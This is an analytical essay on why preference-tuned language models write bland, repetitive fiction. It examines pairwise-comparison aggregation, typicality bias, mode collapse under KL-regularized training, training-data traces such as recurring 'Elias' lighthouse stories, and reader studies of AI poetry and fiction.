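Comparisons can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose 60% of readers rate a divisive story 8 and 40% rate it 1, while everybody rates its rival 7. The means are 5.2 and 7, but the divisive story wins 60% of comparisons because they ignore how strongly each reader prefers one story to the other. With only these two works and β at 0.1, the tuned model would favor the divisive one by about 58 to 1, as in the earlier 60/40 example.

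With a larger majority, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Aouad and colleagues consider an option that 70% of people mildly prefer and 30% strongly oppose. The standard fit favors that option however strong the opposition becomes, even if people sometimes choose at random. Training on comparisons this way doesn't seem likely to make writing inoffensive. A model could keep producing jokes that most readers find slightly funnier and a large minority find hateful.

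The group sizes aren't enough to settle the direction of the error, because the Borda count also depends on the rest of the pool. Add one more story to the 60/40 case:

| Third story in the pool | Divisive story's average win rate | Rival's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| One that everyone rates 4 | 60% | 70% |
| One that everyone rates 7.5 | 60% | 20% |

Nobody's opinion of the first two stories has changed. The mediocre story helps the rival, which beats it every time, while the divisive story loses to it among the 40%. The story rated 7.5 helps the divisive story instead, because the rival never beats the 7.5 story but the divisive story still does among its fans.

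More generally, take the share of the pool that fans rank between the two stories and multiply it by the number of fans. The divisive story wins more comparisons if this product is larger than the same product for detractors. The pool usually consists of drafts from the models being trained, so the result depends heavily on those drafts. If most of them are worse than the compromise but detractors still prefer them to the divisive story, comparisons favor the compromise. If many are slightly better than the compromise, comparisons could favor the divisive story.

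A story that hardly anyone hates and nobody likes much can rank first, even when another story has the highest mean rating and wins a majority against every other work. In an abstract example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and option C is worth 2 to everyone. The means are 6, 2.8 and 2. Option A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. But B wins 40% against A and 90% against C, an average of 65%, so a reward model trained on these comparisons ranks B first.

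Shirali and colleagues call a similar effect "mediocrity promotion". In their example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the best average reward, but comparisons favor medium ones.

They also looked for such reversals in Pew Research Center opinion surveys, after estimating how strongly different political groups favored each answer. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from very likely to not at all likely. When every answer was equally common in the pool, the Borda count put the third answer first, although each group ranked it second or third. The average reward favored "not at all likely". Changing how often the answers appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the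 1,519 questions, and the top answer for 136. The data are survey answers rather than poems, and the strengths of preference come from a model, but the results suggest that the pool matters outside invented examples.

Developers may change the pool without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's drafts often cluster around a few answers, with many near-copies of each. The number of near-copies can affect the reward even though it is little evidence of what people like. Rankings of AI models have the same weakness. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that strategically choosing which models to enter could raise a model by up to 15 places under the Borda count.

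Processing the votes before training can change the winner again. Halpern and colleagues write that many developers reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice. The reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks works by how many others they beat by majority vote. In the 60/40 case with a mediocre third story, the divisive story beats both others and comes first, although the Borda count puts it second.

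Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable responses and downranking polarizing ones, and mention the classic criticism that this can favor bland responses. These examples complicate that usual description, which is fair when the pool contains plenty of middling work. With only two works, the Borda count is just a majority vote. Maskin (2025), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, defends the rule because it takes some account of how intensely people prefer one option to another. The rule treats a preference as stronger when more options lie between the two, so how well it measures intensity depends on which works are in the pool.

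### When comparisons and mean ratings agree

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the reward model does rank works by mean rating. A reader's disagreement with the average is their rating of a work minus the work's mean. If these disagreements follow the same distribution for every work and are independent between works, and even a small lead in the mean wins extra comparisons, the model's ranking matches the ranking by mean. A higher mean then shifts a work's whole distribution of ratings upward without changing its shape, so the work wins more often against everything in the pool.

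This assumption is reasonable if people disagree because of mood or carelessness. It fails when some works are polarizing and others aren't. In the three-story example, readers rate the surreal story 3 points above or below its mean, but they all rate the melancholic one exactly at its mean. Independence is also doubtful, since someone who loves one surreal story will probably like the next one too. The uneven spread of ratings across the twelve stories about an AI's shutdown suggests that real fiction may violate the condition.

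Aouad and colleagues give another condition, which allows polarizing works as long as the disagreement is symmetric. For each reader who rates the surreal story 3 points above its mean and the black comedy 3 points below its own, there must be a reader with the opposite deviations. If readers also choose with some randomness, but more consistently when their preference is strong, the work that wins a majority always has the higher mean.

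The three-story example is symmetric, so the surreal story and the compromise would tie if readers always chose the one they preferred. Randomness in their choices can break that tie. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the group that prefers the surreal story by 2 points chooses it 88% of the time, and the group that prefers the compromise by 4 points chooses it 98% of the time, so the compromise wins about 55% of comparisons. But the 60/40 case isn't symmetric, because fans are 2.8 points above the mean and detractors are 4.2 below, and the majority there chooses the story with the lower mean.

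The standard fit averages win rates over the whole pool, so it can get the ranking wrong even when disagreement is symmetric. Aouad and colleagues propose a loss that depends only on whether the fitted ranking agrees with each choice. In simulations with AI stand-ins for users, this loss reduced disagreement with the population's mean preferences from 12% to 8%.

I would not generally rely on randomness in readers' choices to reveal how strong their preferences are. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in both cases, so the win rates are the same although the stakes are very different.

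### What comparisons can't recover

Could a better algorithm recover the mean ratings from comparisons? Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that none can do so in general, even with unlimited data. Their proof needs only two works and two populations. With 5 added to all their numbers to fit a rating scale, it goes like this:

| | Surreal story, half of readers | Surreal story, other half | Surreal story's mean | Rival's rating from everyone |
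|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Population 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The surreal story wins exactly half of its comparisons in both populations. The data are identical, so an algorithm has to give the same ranking for both. But the surreal story has the higher mean in the first population and the lower mean in the second, so any ranking is wrong for at least one of them. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people who choose with some randomness. Comparisons still contain enough information about the mean for theorists to bound the worst-case loss.

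We can't even tell from pairwise comparisons which story is the compromise. Suppose half of readers rank three stories A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A. Every pair splits evenly, and C is everyone's second choice. If the rankings were A, B, C and C, B, A instead, the pairs would still split evenly, but B would be everyone's second choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a swap like this to show that, among voting rules that award points by rank, only the Borda count and its rescaled versions can be calculated from pairwise win rates alone.

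A developer who wanted to give works extra credit for being someone's favorite would therefore need more information about each reader. *Leaderboard Hacking* tests a rule that gives one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. This rule would favor A and B over C in the first set of rankings, but it requires each voter's complete ranking.

Recording who made each choice would help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions about how tastes vary, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of tastes in a population. How long people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

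The more direct solution is to ask people how strongly they prefer one work to another. Whitfill and Slocum had five labelers state how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. According to the labelers, this took only about 6% to 10% longer than choosing a winner. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Because Whitfill and Slocum wanted to know which improvements matter most to a single developer, it was reasonable for them to divide each labeler's amounts by that person's usual spread. If a developer wanted to average different readers' tastes, the same adjustment would hide whether one reader cares more than another.

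## Explanations that need no disagreement: familiarity, optimization and training data

Averaging different readers' ratings is probably not the whole explanation for bland and repetitive work. Even if one reader with steady tastes judged everything, there are good reasons to expect that the model would not simply write whatever that reader loved, however strange. The reader might favor familiar wording without noticing it. Training might turn a slight preference into a near-total one. Or the model might have learned from a narrow set of example stories before the reader judged anything.

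### A liking for the familiar

Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and readily accept text that is easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters bring these habits to preference data. They call the result typicality bias and model the reward as

r(y) = quality(y) + α · log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the base model gives a text. It stands in for familiarity, because a base model learns to predict a vast amount of ordinary writing. α measures the bias. If it is zero, raters respond only to quality.

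Suppose the base model also serves as the reference model. The ideal tuned model then gives each text a probability proportional to p(y) · exp(r(y)/β), as before. The familiarity term contributes exp(α · log p(y)/β), which is just p(y) raised to the power α/β. So q(y) is proportional to

p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality(y)/β)

Any positive α makes the exponent on p(y) greater than 1, which widens the ratios between probabilities. A smaller β makes the exponent larger.

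Suppose the model knows four equally good jokes about coffee. With α at 0.5, tuning changes how often it tells each one:

| Joke | Before tuning | After tuning, β = 1 | After tuning, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 47.0% | 83.8% |
| B | 30% | 30.5% | 14.9% |
| C | 20% | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| D | 10% | 5.9% | 0.02% |

Without the bias, the shares would stay at 40, 30, 20 and 10, because the jokes are equally good. The bias acts as a tiebreaker, but it can also outweigh real differences in quality. For D to match A's share when β is 0.1, D would have to be 0.83 points better, enough for an unbiased rater to choose it over A about 70% of the time. Without the bias, 53% would be enough.

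None of this requires a second rater. If all readers had identical taste, including the same bias, the table wouldn't change.

To look for the bias in real judgments, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated chatbot answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1's base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5's, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. In all 28,283 pairs, with an adjustment for correctness, α was slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

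This is decent evidence that raters lean toward the typical, but one of two equally correct answers may still be clearer or more complete, and a base model may assign clear answers a higher probability. HelpSteer also consists of answers to an assistant's users, who usually don't want a surreal story. Zhang and colleagues found a similar lean in four more preference datasets, where the preferred response was the more likely one in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. They couldn't match those pairs on correctness, and GPT-4 did the judging in one dataset.

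I would also be careful about putting the HelpSteer estimates into the formula, because α there multiplies the log-probability of the whole text, while the estimates use the average per token (a word or piece of a word). For two jokes of 20 tokens each, 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.03 on the whole text. With β at 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.3, and joke A's share would rise only from 40% to 44%. For two stories of 500 tokens each, the exponent would be about 1.01, and raising it above 2 would take a β of around 0.001. So the measured bias is probably too weak to make stories collapse unless the KL penalty is very weak.

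### Asking for five jokes instead of one

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, Verbalized Sampling, that requires no retraining. The user prompts the model for several responses and the probability of each. Even if a model keeps giving the most typical joke when asked for one, the most typical list of five jokes should contain five different ones.

The change can be striking. Asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," a model repeatedly had a woman named Elara vanish from her side of the bed. With the new prompt, it wrote about a friend's curt email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables. To measure such changes, Zhang and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and scored how far apart the texts were:

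| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

The values in the last row are 1.6 to 2.1 times those in the first, but most of the gain in each column comes from asking for a list. In human ratings of stories, most of the gain came from adding probabilities. Raters scored the stories' dissimilarity, on a scale from 1 to 4, at 2.74 for direct requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities.

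Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found little or no benefit from the probabilities. They compared prompts while building a system that sends each request to the language model likely to give the most varied good answers. Their score is the total quality of all the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. On open-ended requests such as "Tell me a funny joke", with 50 answers per request, asking for every answer the model could think of scored 10.0% with a small Llama model and 11.0% with GPT-4o. Adding probabilities lowered the scores to 9.2% and 8.7%. With a system prompt in Zhang and colleagues' style, the probabilities made almost no difference. For these reasons, they left the method out of their main experiments. They also found that answers get worse further down a list, which is a drawback of both kinds of prompt.

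Repetition is easier to reduce in character names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured how often two characters drawn at random shared a name in 44,782 stories by 20 models. With ordinary prompts, this happened 7.3% of the time on average. They then had each model write a story with blanks for the names, propose several sets of names with probabilities, and use a set drawn from these. That alone reduced repetition by 89% on average. Adding a counter that penalized names already used in other stories brought the reduction to 95%. An ordinary prompt can't apply this penalty because the model has no record of what it wrote for other requests.

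These results show that tuned models can still produce a lot more variety than they do by default, but not why the default narrowed. Asking for a list of five different jokes would increase variety whether the cause was typicality bias, averaging or something else.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues also tried banning a list of names, and models began to repeat new ones instead. This suggests that the repetition comes from a general tendency to settle on whichever option is slightly ahead, rather than from something specific to the name Elara.

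### How a slight lead becomes a monopoly

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a perfectly trained model would look like. (Reinforcement learning is the general name for training a model to earn higher rewards.) Their answer follows from the same ideal solution. For any two works A and B,

q(A)/q(B) = [p(A)/p(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

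Suppose that A and B start out equally likely and A scores 0.1 points higher. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a very weak preference, with A winning 52.5% of comparisons. The tuned model's preference depends on β:

| β | Odds of writing A rather than B | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |
| 0.001 | More than 10^43 to 1 | Practically 100% |

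GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 a commonly used value of β. But β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Real training runs also get nowhere near odds of 10^43 to 1. Still, when a developer uses a weak penalty, the target of training is a model that writes one thing, and more computing power or better data would only bring the model closer to that target.

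Tied scores don't guarantee variety. If A and B score the same, the exponential equals 1 and the odds stay where they were in the reference model. A model that was 15 times as likely to set a story in a lighthouse as in an airport stays that way at any value of β. If the airport story scores 0.1 points higher, the two settings become equally likely when β is about 0.037. With β at 0.1, 85% of the stories are still set in a lighthouse, but with β at 0.01, more than 99.9% are set in an airport. A balanced mixture requires a β in a narrow range, and that range differs from one pair of works to the next.

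The ideal solution describes where training should end. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path that training takes when the only goal is a higher expected reward. In their simplified setting, the logarithm of q(A)/q(B) changes at the rate

q(A) · a(A) − q(B) · a(B)

where a is a work's score minus the model's current average. Each work's update is multiplied by its own probability, because a model gets credit for a good work only when it writes one. Works that are already common therefore pull ahead of equally good works that are rare.

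For example, suppose A and B both score 1 and a bad story, C, scores 0. The model starts by writing them 30%, 20% and 50% of the time. Solving the equations shows what happens as C disappears:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| When C has fallen to 1% | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| When C has fallen to 0.1% | 93% | 7% | 0.1% |

A began 1.5 times as likely as B and was nearly five times as likely by the second row, although no reader preferred it.

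Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, even with equal rewards, but their equation implies that it happens only when there are also worse alternatives. If A and B were the only stories, both would score exactly the average, both updates would be zero, and the split would stay at 60 to 40. Any real model, though, starts with plenty of worse alternatives. In a grid experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave two end points the same reward but let 35 routes lead to one and only 7 to the other. After training with a standard method, the model chose the end point with 35 routes nearly 100% of the time. Something similar could happen to plots if a model knows many ways to tell one story and few ways to tell another.

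A KL penalty counteracts this, and the ideal solution would return A and B to a 60 to 40 split, since they are tied. But training may not reach that solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a reason. To spread its probability correctly over many good stories, a model has to get the odds right at every word where the stories diverge, whereas to produce a single good story it only has to learn which word comes next. When β is small, the penalty for dropping the other stories is slight, so an imperfect model tends to end up with very few. This is a qualitative prediction rather than a measurement.

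Researchers disagree about which part of the method causes the narrowing. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes it to the direction in which training measures the KL divergence, and says this direction reinforces the first high-scoring solution the model finds. GX-Chen and colleagues answer that a flexible enough model can match a varied target with either direction, so the shape of the target matters more.

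If all readers had identical taste, these mechanisms would work just as well. They predict sameness, but they don't favor inoffensive work.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They measured diversity by comparing the meanings of 16 answers to each prompt. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept an average of 93% of its diversity across 15 tasks. In another version, a reinforcement learning stage with no KL penalty raised diversity slightly. So diversity doesn't always collapse in full-scale training. But on grade-school math, where the training rewarded correct answers directly, the same kind of stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity in a third version. None of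 these runs rewarded good fiction, so they don't show what a strong reward for stories would do.

### Elias in the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", a thousand times each to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. Three are names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven are occupations such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian, and the last is "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2% of the stories. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

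These words are rare in ordinary fiction. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels. It was almost as rare in the web text used to train Olmo 3's base model. This is a problem for the familiarity explanation, because typicality bias should push a model toward what is common in ordinary writing. But it doesn't refute that explanation, because Hamilton and Mimno counted words in the training text and didn't measure what a base model would write when asked for a story. A lighthouse might still be a likely setting for a story that begins with no other instructions.

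They then searched the data that the Allen Institute used to turn the base model into an assistant. It contained 78,958 stories, of which only 3,053, just under 4%, included any of the 11 words. The share rose with each stage of training:

| Training stage | Stories | Share with one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Direct preference optimization | 6,876 | 8.0% |
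| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, contained most of the lighthouse-type stories, but these stories made up a larger share of the preference data. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that small datasets can have a disproportionate effect when combined with powerful training algorithms.

These stories may have caused the habit, but the trace doesn't establish that, because Hamilton and Mimno didn't retrain Olmo 3 without them. Where the data consisted of chosen and rejected answers, they counted only the chosen ones. If Elias was just as common in the rejected stories, the preferences didn't train the model to favor him. The habit is harder to trace in the other three models because their training data isn't public. Models may pick it up from each other, since developers often use one model's answers as examples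 for the next.

Even on a generous reading, the training data can't be the whole cause. "Elias" was about 46 times as common in the models' stories as in the stories used to tune Olmo 3. Something must amplify a pattern found in 4% of the examples until it dominates the output, and the mechanisms GX-Chen and Sinha describe could do that. The effect would depend on which stories the model was already somewhat more likely to write.

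If every reader had the same taste, a model trained on these examples would presumably still learn about Elias. Readers' tastes matter only if they affected which stories got into the data.

### Where the variety goes

Checking when a model loses variety during training is a better test of the averaging explanation. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward model and no comparisons between works, so if variety disappears at that stage, an average rating can't be the direct cause.

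Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of Olmo 3 through the same sequence of methods with different data. Think learned to reason step by step before answering, and Instruct learned to answer directly. The table gives each stage's effect on diversity as a share of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
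|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Both versions lost most of their variety while copying examples. The difference between them probably comes from the sources of those examples, since Think's came from only two AI models. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model but used a broader mix of sources, and it typically recovered about 40% of the lost diversity. Preference optimization then removed much of the recovered diversity. It may have reduced Think's diversity less only because there was little left to remove.

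On story prompts, the base model's 16 attempts amounted to about seven distinct stories, and each finished model's amounted to fewer than three. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so some of the lost variety was evidently bad writing.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with poems, using the Tulu 3 family of models. The diversity score fell from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after preference optimization. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for about 70% of the loss, but preference optimization still cut the remaining diversity by almost half.

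Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning more closely in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured how much features such as genre, location and the main character's name varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among the released assistant versions, larger models wrote less varied stories. The assistant versions had also gone through preference tuning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned models themselves, and the stories became less varied as they used more examples and as a model fitted those examples more closely.

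Their explanation is that a model trained on examples learns how to write a good answer, as intended, but also learns which subjects the examples tend to cover. To separate the two, they labeled training texts with their topics and similar features, then fine-tuned the model to write well on a given topic without training it to choose the topic. For stories, this closed about 85% of the diversity gap with the base model. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because removing the suspected cause also removed most of the effect.

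Averaging could still have an indirect effect. The models that supplied Olmo 3's examples had also gone through post-training. If preference tuning had already pushed them toward compromise work, a model trained to copy them would produce similar work without being trained on any ratings. The stage at which a model loses variety therefore shows how the narrowing reached that model, but not necessarily where it began.

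### Rules against giving offense

Developers also train models to refuse or soften some requests for sexual, violent or hateful material, and to stay neutral on contested questions, which Lambert included in his list of causes. Much good fiction deals with these subjects. A model trained to avoid them might apply the same caution to a murder, a cruel narrator or a character with strong political views.

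This explanation predicts inoffensive stories even if every reader shared a taste for cruelty, because the limits come from the developer. Optimizing for those readers' average rating would instead favor cruel stories.

The evidence is thin. Hamilton and Mimno noticed that many of the stories used to tune Olmo 3 were fan fiction, and some contained crude jokes or adult material, yet the model doesn't usually write anything like that. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and toward the "safest" examples, but leave the question to future work. Their figures weakly support this idea. Of all the sources they list, a safety dataset had the highest share of stories with one of the 11 words, at 22.8%, but that was only 23 of 101 stories.

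Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's steepest losses came on tasks involving values or contested claims. On PRISM, a set of conversations about such topics, it lost 78% of the base model's diversity. They attribute this to the narrow set of training examples, although it looks like the result of training for neutrality. Think's answers to the same question still tended to contradict each other, more than Instruct's did, which wouldn't happen if the model were consistently neutral. Neither study retrained a model without its safety data, which would be the natural way to test whether training for neutrality caused the loss.

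Content rules also leave a lot unexplained. They might rule out a brothel, but not an airport, a dentist or a man named Kevin. The surreal shutdown story also breaks no rule that a developer would be likely to write. If models avoid stories like it, the cause must be something other than harmlessness training.

### When readers also disagree

Familiarity and disagreement can together produce a result that neither would produce alone. When two equal groups compared the surreal story, the black comedy and the melancholic story, every pair split evenly and all three got the same score. If the reference model writes the melancholic story 60% of the time and the others 20% each, tuning on these tied scores leaves those shares unchanged. Adding a typicality bias to the pooled scores, with α at 0.5 and β at 0.1 as in the joke example, makes the exponent 6 and raises the melancholic story's share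 to 99.7%. The two groups' preferences canceled out, so only the bias they had in common changed the model's output.

Optimization adds to the effect of averaging more simply, by magnifying the lead of the work with the highest average rating. A developer could therefore get much more variety by raising β while still optimizing for the average, although the model would also write more works that readers like less.

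The explanations compete more directly when applied to the lighthouse stories. A story about a lighthouse keeper's secret could be a compromise that nobody minds, something most readers sincerely like, or an accident of the examples that training then magnified. Hamilton and Mimno counted words and collected no ratings, so their study can't distinguish between these possibilities. It would help to collect individual readers' ratings of such stories, or to train the same model twice, once on pooled judgments and once on those of a single reader who loves surreal fiction. If averaging is the main cause, the second model should write surreal stories that the first one avoids. If optimization also contributes, those surreal stories may all be nearly the same.

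## The case for optimizing the average

When someone types "Write me a story", the model's developer usually knows nothing about them. In the three-story example, this person is as likely to rate the surreal story 3 as 9 but is certain to rate the melancholic one 7, so the melancholic story has the higher expected rating. It is also better for the least satisfied reader, who would rate it 7 and the surreal story 3.

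Optimizing the average is ordinary utilitarianism, which holds that the best choice is the one that produces the most total satisfaction, counting everyone equally. For a fixed number of readers, the choice with the highest total also has the highest mean. Aouad and colleagues point out that widely accepted axioms support adding up people's utilities this way. The argument goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in the 1950s that society must rank its options by a weighted sum of individual utilities if two conditions hold. Individuals and society must both choose consistently among gambles, and society must be indifferent between two options whenever every individual is.

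Aouad and colleagues note in a footnote that their utilities describe certain outcomes, whereas the theorem is about gambles. If a reader would rather toss a coin between a story they would rate 9 and one they would rate 3 than accept a certain 7, then in the theorem's sense the 7 is worth less to that reader than the midpoint of the other two, even though it is above the midpoint on the rating scale. The defense is therefore strongest for readers who would take the 7, probably including most people who want a bedtime story but perhaps few literary prize judges.

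### How far tuning falls short of the best average

Someone who accepts the average as the goal can still ask whether preference tuning reaches it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the shortfall with a ratio from voting theory:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the tuned model delivers

A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 5 means that readers get a fifth of the benefit they could have had from the best model within the same KL limit. Gölz and colleagues calculate the worst case over all populations of readers, so the distortion for any particular population can be lower than their figures but not higher.

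Like the Borda count theorem, their analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any work any score. They also assume that each reader's utility for a work lies between 0 and 1, and that each reader chooses with some randomness, following a personal Bradley-Terry model:

P(reader picks x over y) = 1 / [1 + exp(−b · (u(x) − u(y)))]

Here u is the reader's utility, and b is what Gölz and colleagues call the temperature. (They write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.) Despite the name, a higher b makes choices less random. If each reader supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (b/2) · (1 + exp(−b))/(1 − exp(−b)). Without a KL limit, standard preference tuning amounts to choosing the work with the highest Borda count, and its distortion is at most the square of that figure:

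| b | How often a reader picks a work worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The problem is worst when readers are consistent (b is high). Such readers pick the work they prefer almost every time, even if the preference is mild, so a stronger preference can hardly change their votes.

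The lower limit comes from a case of sharply split tastes. With b at 10, suppose that 4.8% of readers get a utility of 1 from the surreal story and nothing from any other, while everyone else gets 0.01 from each of the other stories and nothing from the surreal one. The surreal story's fans pick it every time, and the rest are almost indifferent and pick it 47.5% of the time, so it ties with every rival. Yet its average utility is 0.048, five times its rivals' 0.0095. Comparisons undervalue the polarizing work here, much as the averaging explanation suggests. But the ratio is large because every available story is close to worthless to most readers. The difference in average utility is less than 0.04, or about a third of a point on a scale from 1 to 10.

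Gölz and colleagues' most striking result is that, with a KL limit, the distortion of standard tuning can grow exponentially with b. Their proof uses three options. With b at 10 and suitable numbers, it could look like this:

| Story | Utility to 99.97% of readers | Utility to the other 0.03% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite | 1 | 0 | 0.9997 |
| Pleasant | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cult | 0 | 1 | 0.0003 |

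Suppose the favorite is about 22,000 times as common in the comparison pool as either of the others. The pleasant and cult stories are then compared almost entirely with the favorite, and both nearly always lose. The pleasant story wins 0.027% of these contests and the cult story wins 0.035%, because a few devoted fans prefer it, so the reward model scores the cult story higher. Suppose also that the reference model writes the pleasant and cult stories about equally often, and the favorite so rarely that the KL limit keeps it rare. Tuning then moves nearly all of the output to the cult story, and readers get about 1/330 of the average utility they would have gotten from the pleasant story.

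The model ends up with a story that three readers in 10,000 love, while a developer who could see the true average would have chosen the one that nearly everybody mildly enjoys. This is the opposite of the usual complaint about inoffensive writing. Gölz and colleagues recommend an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of outputs that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mix within the KL limit. Its worst-case distortion matches the lowest figure in the first table.

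Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss isn't inherent in the standard method. They attribute it to a mismatch between the works people compare and the works the reference model tends to write. In the example, the favorite appears in most of the comparisons, but the model almost never writes it. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

Their analysis covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference tuning, modified by reward clipping, which caps extreme scores. In a regime they describe as representative, worst-case distortion grows roughly in proportion to b · B, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of how much more common a work is in one distribution than in the other. B is 4.6 for a hundredfold mismatch and only 13.8 for a millionfold one. With no mismatch, distortion is within a constant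 factor of the best any method can guarantee.

A plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that "RLHF does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences". That seems right, but the summary's claim that a well-matched model can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible one is a little generous, because the best guarantee gets worse as b rises.

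For creative work, the size of the mismatch depends on where the judgments come from. If people compare the model's own drafts, the mismatch is small, at least at first. A developer who fits a reward model to votes on human-written Reddit stories, then uses it to tune a chatbot whose writing is nothing like those stories, faces a larger one.

Neither paper questions the average as a goal. In the three-story example, a model with a distortion of 1, the best possible value, would write the melancholic story every time.

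### Blind comparisons with human writers

General readers often like what these models write. The best-known evidence is a pair of poetry experiments that Porter and Machery published in 2024, using the now outdated ChatGPT-3.5. In the first, according to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a famous poet such as Chaucer, Dickinson or Plath and five by the chatbot in that poet's style. They did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart.

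In the second experiment, another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told one group that people had written the poems, told another that AI had, and told a third nothing about who wrote them. According to Nature Asia, the third group rated the AI poems more favorably than the human ones. On 13 of the qualities, the group told that the poems were by AI gave lower ratings than the group told they were by people, regardless of who had written the poems. Porter and Machery suggest that readers found the AI poems more direct and easier to understand.

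The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticizes the poems in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He and the participants could both be right, since people may enjoy a banal poem, and someone who wants to maximize mean satisfaction has no reason to give an expert's opinion extra weight. The result may also owe more to the difficulty of Chaucer than to the quality of ChatGPT's poems.

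Newer studies of fiction have had similar results. In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,498 adults read either a human story or an AI story. They told half of the readers that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had. Readers found the AI story better and more absorbing, and they rated either story higher when they thought a person had written it. The researchers assigned the labels independently of the true authorship, so the labels shouldn't explain the AI story's advantage, even though the test wasn't blind. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers' preference for AI work was particularly strong when they wrongly believed that a person had written it.

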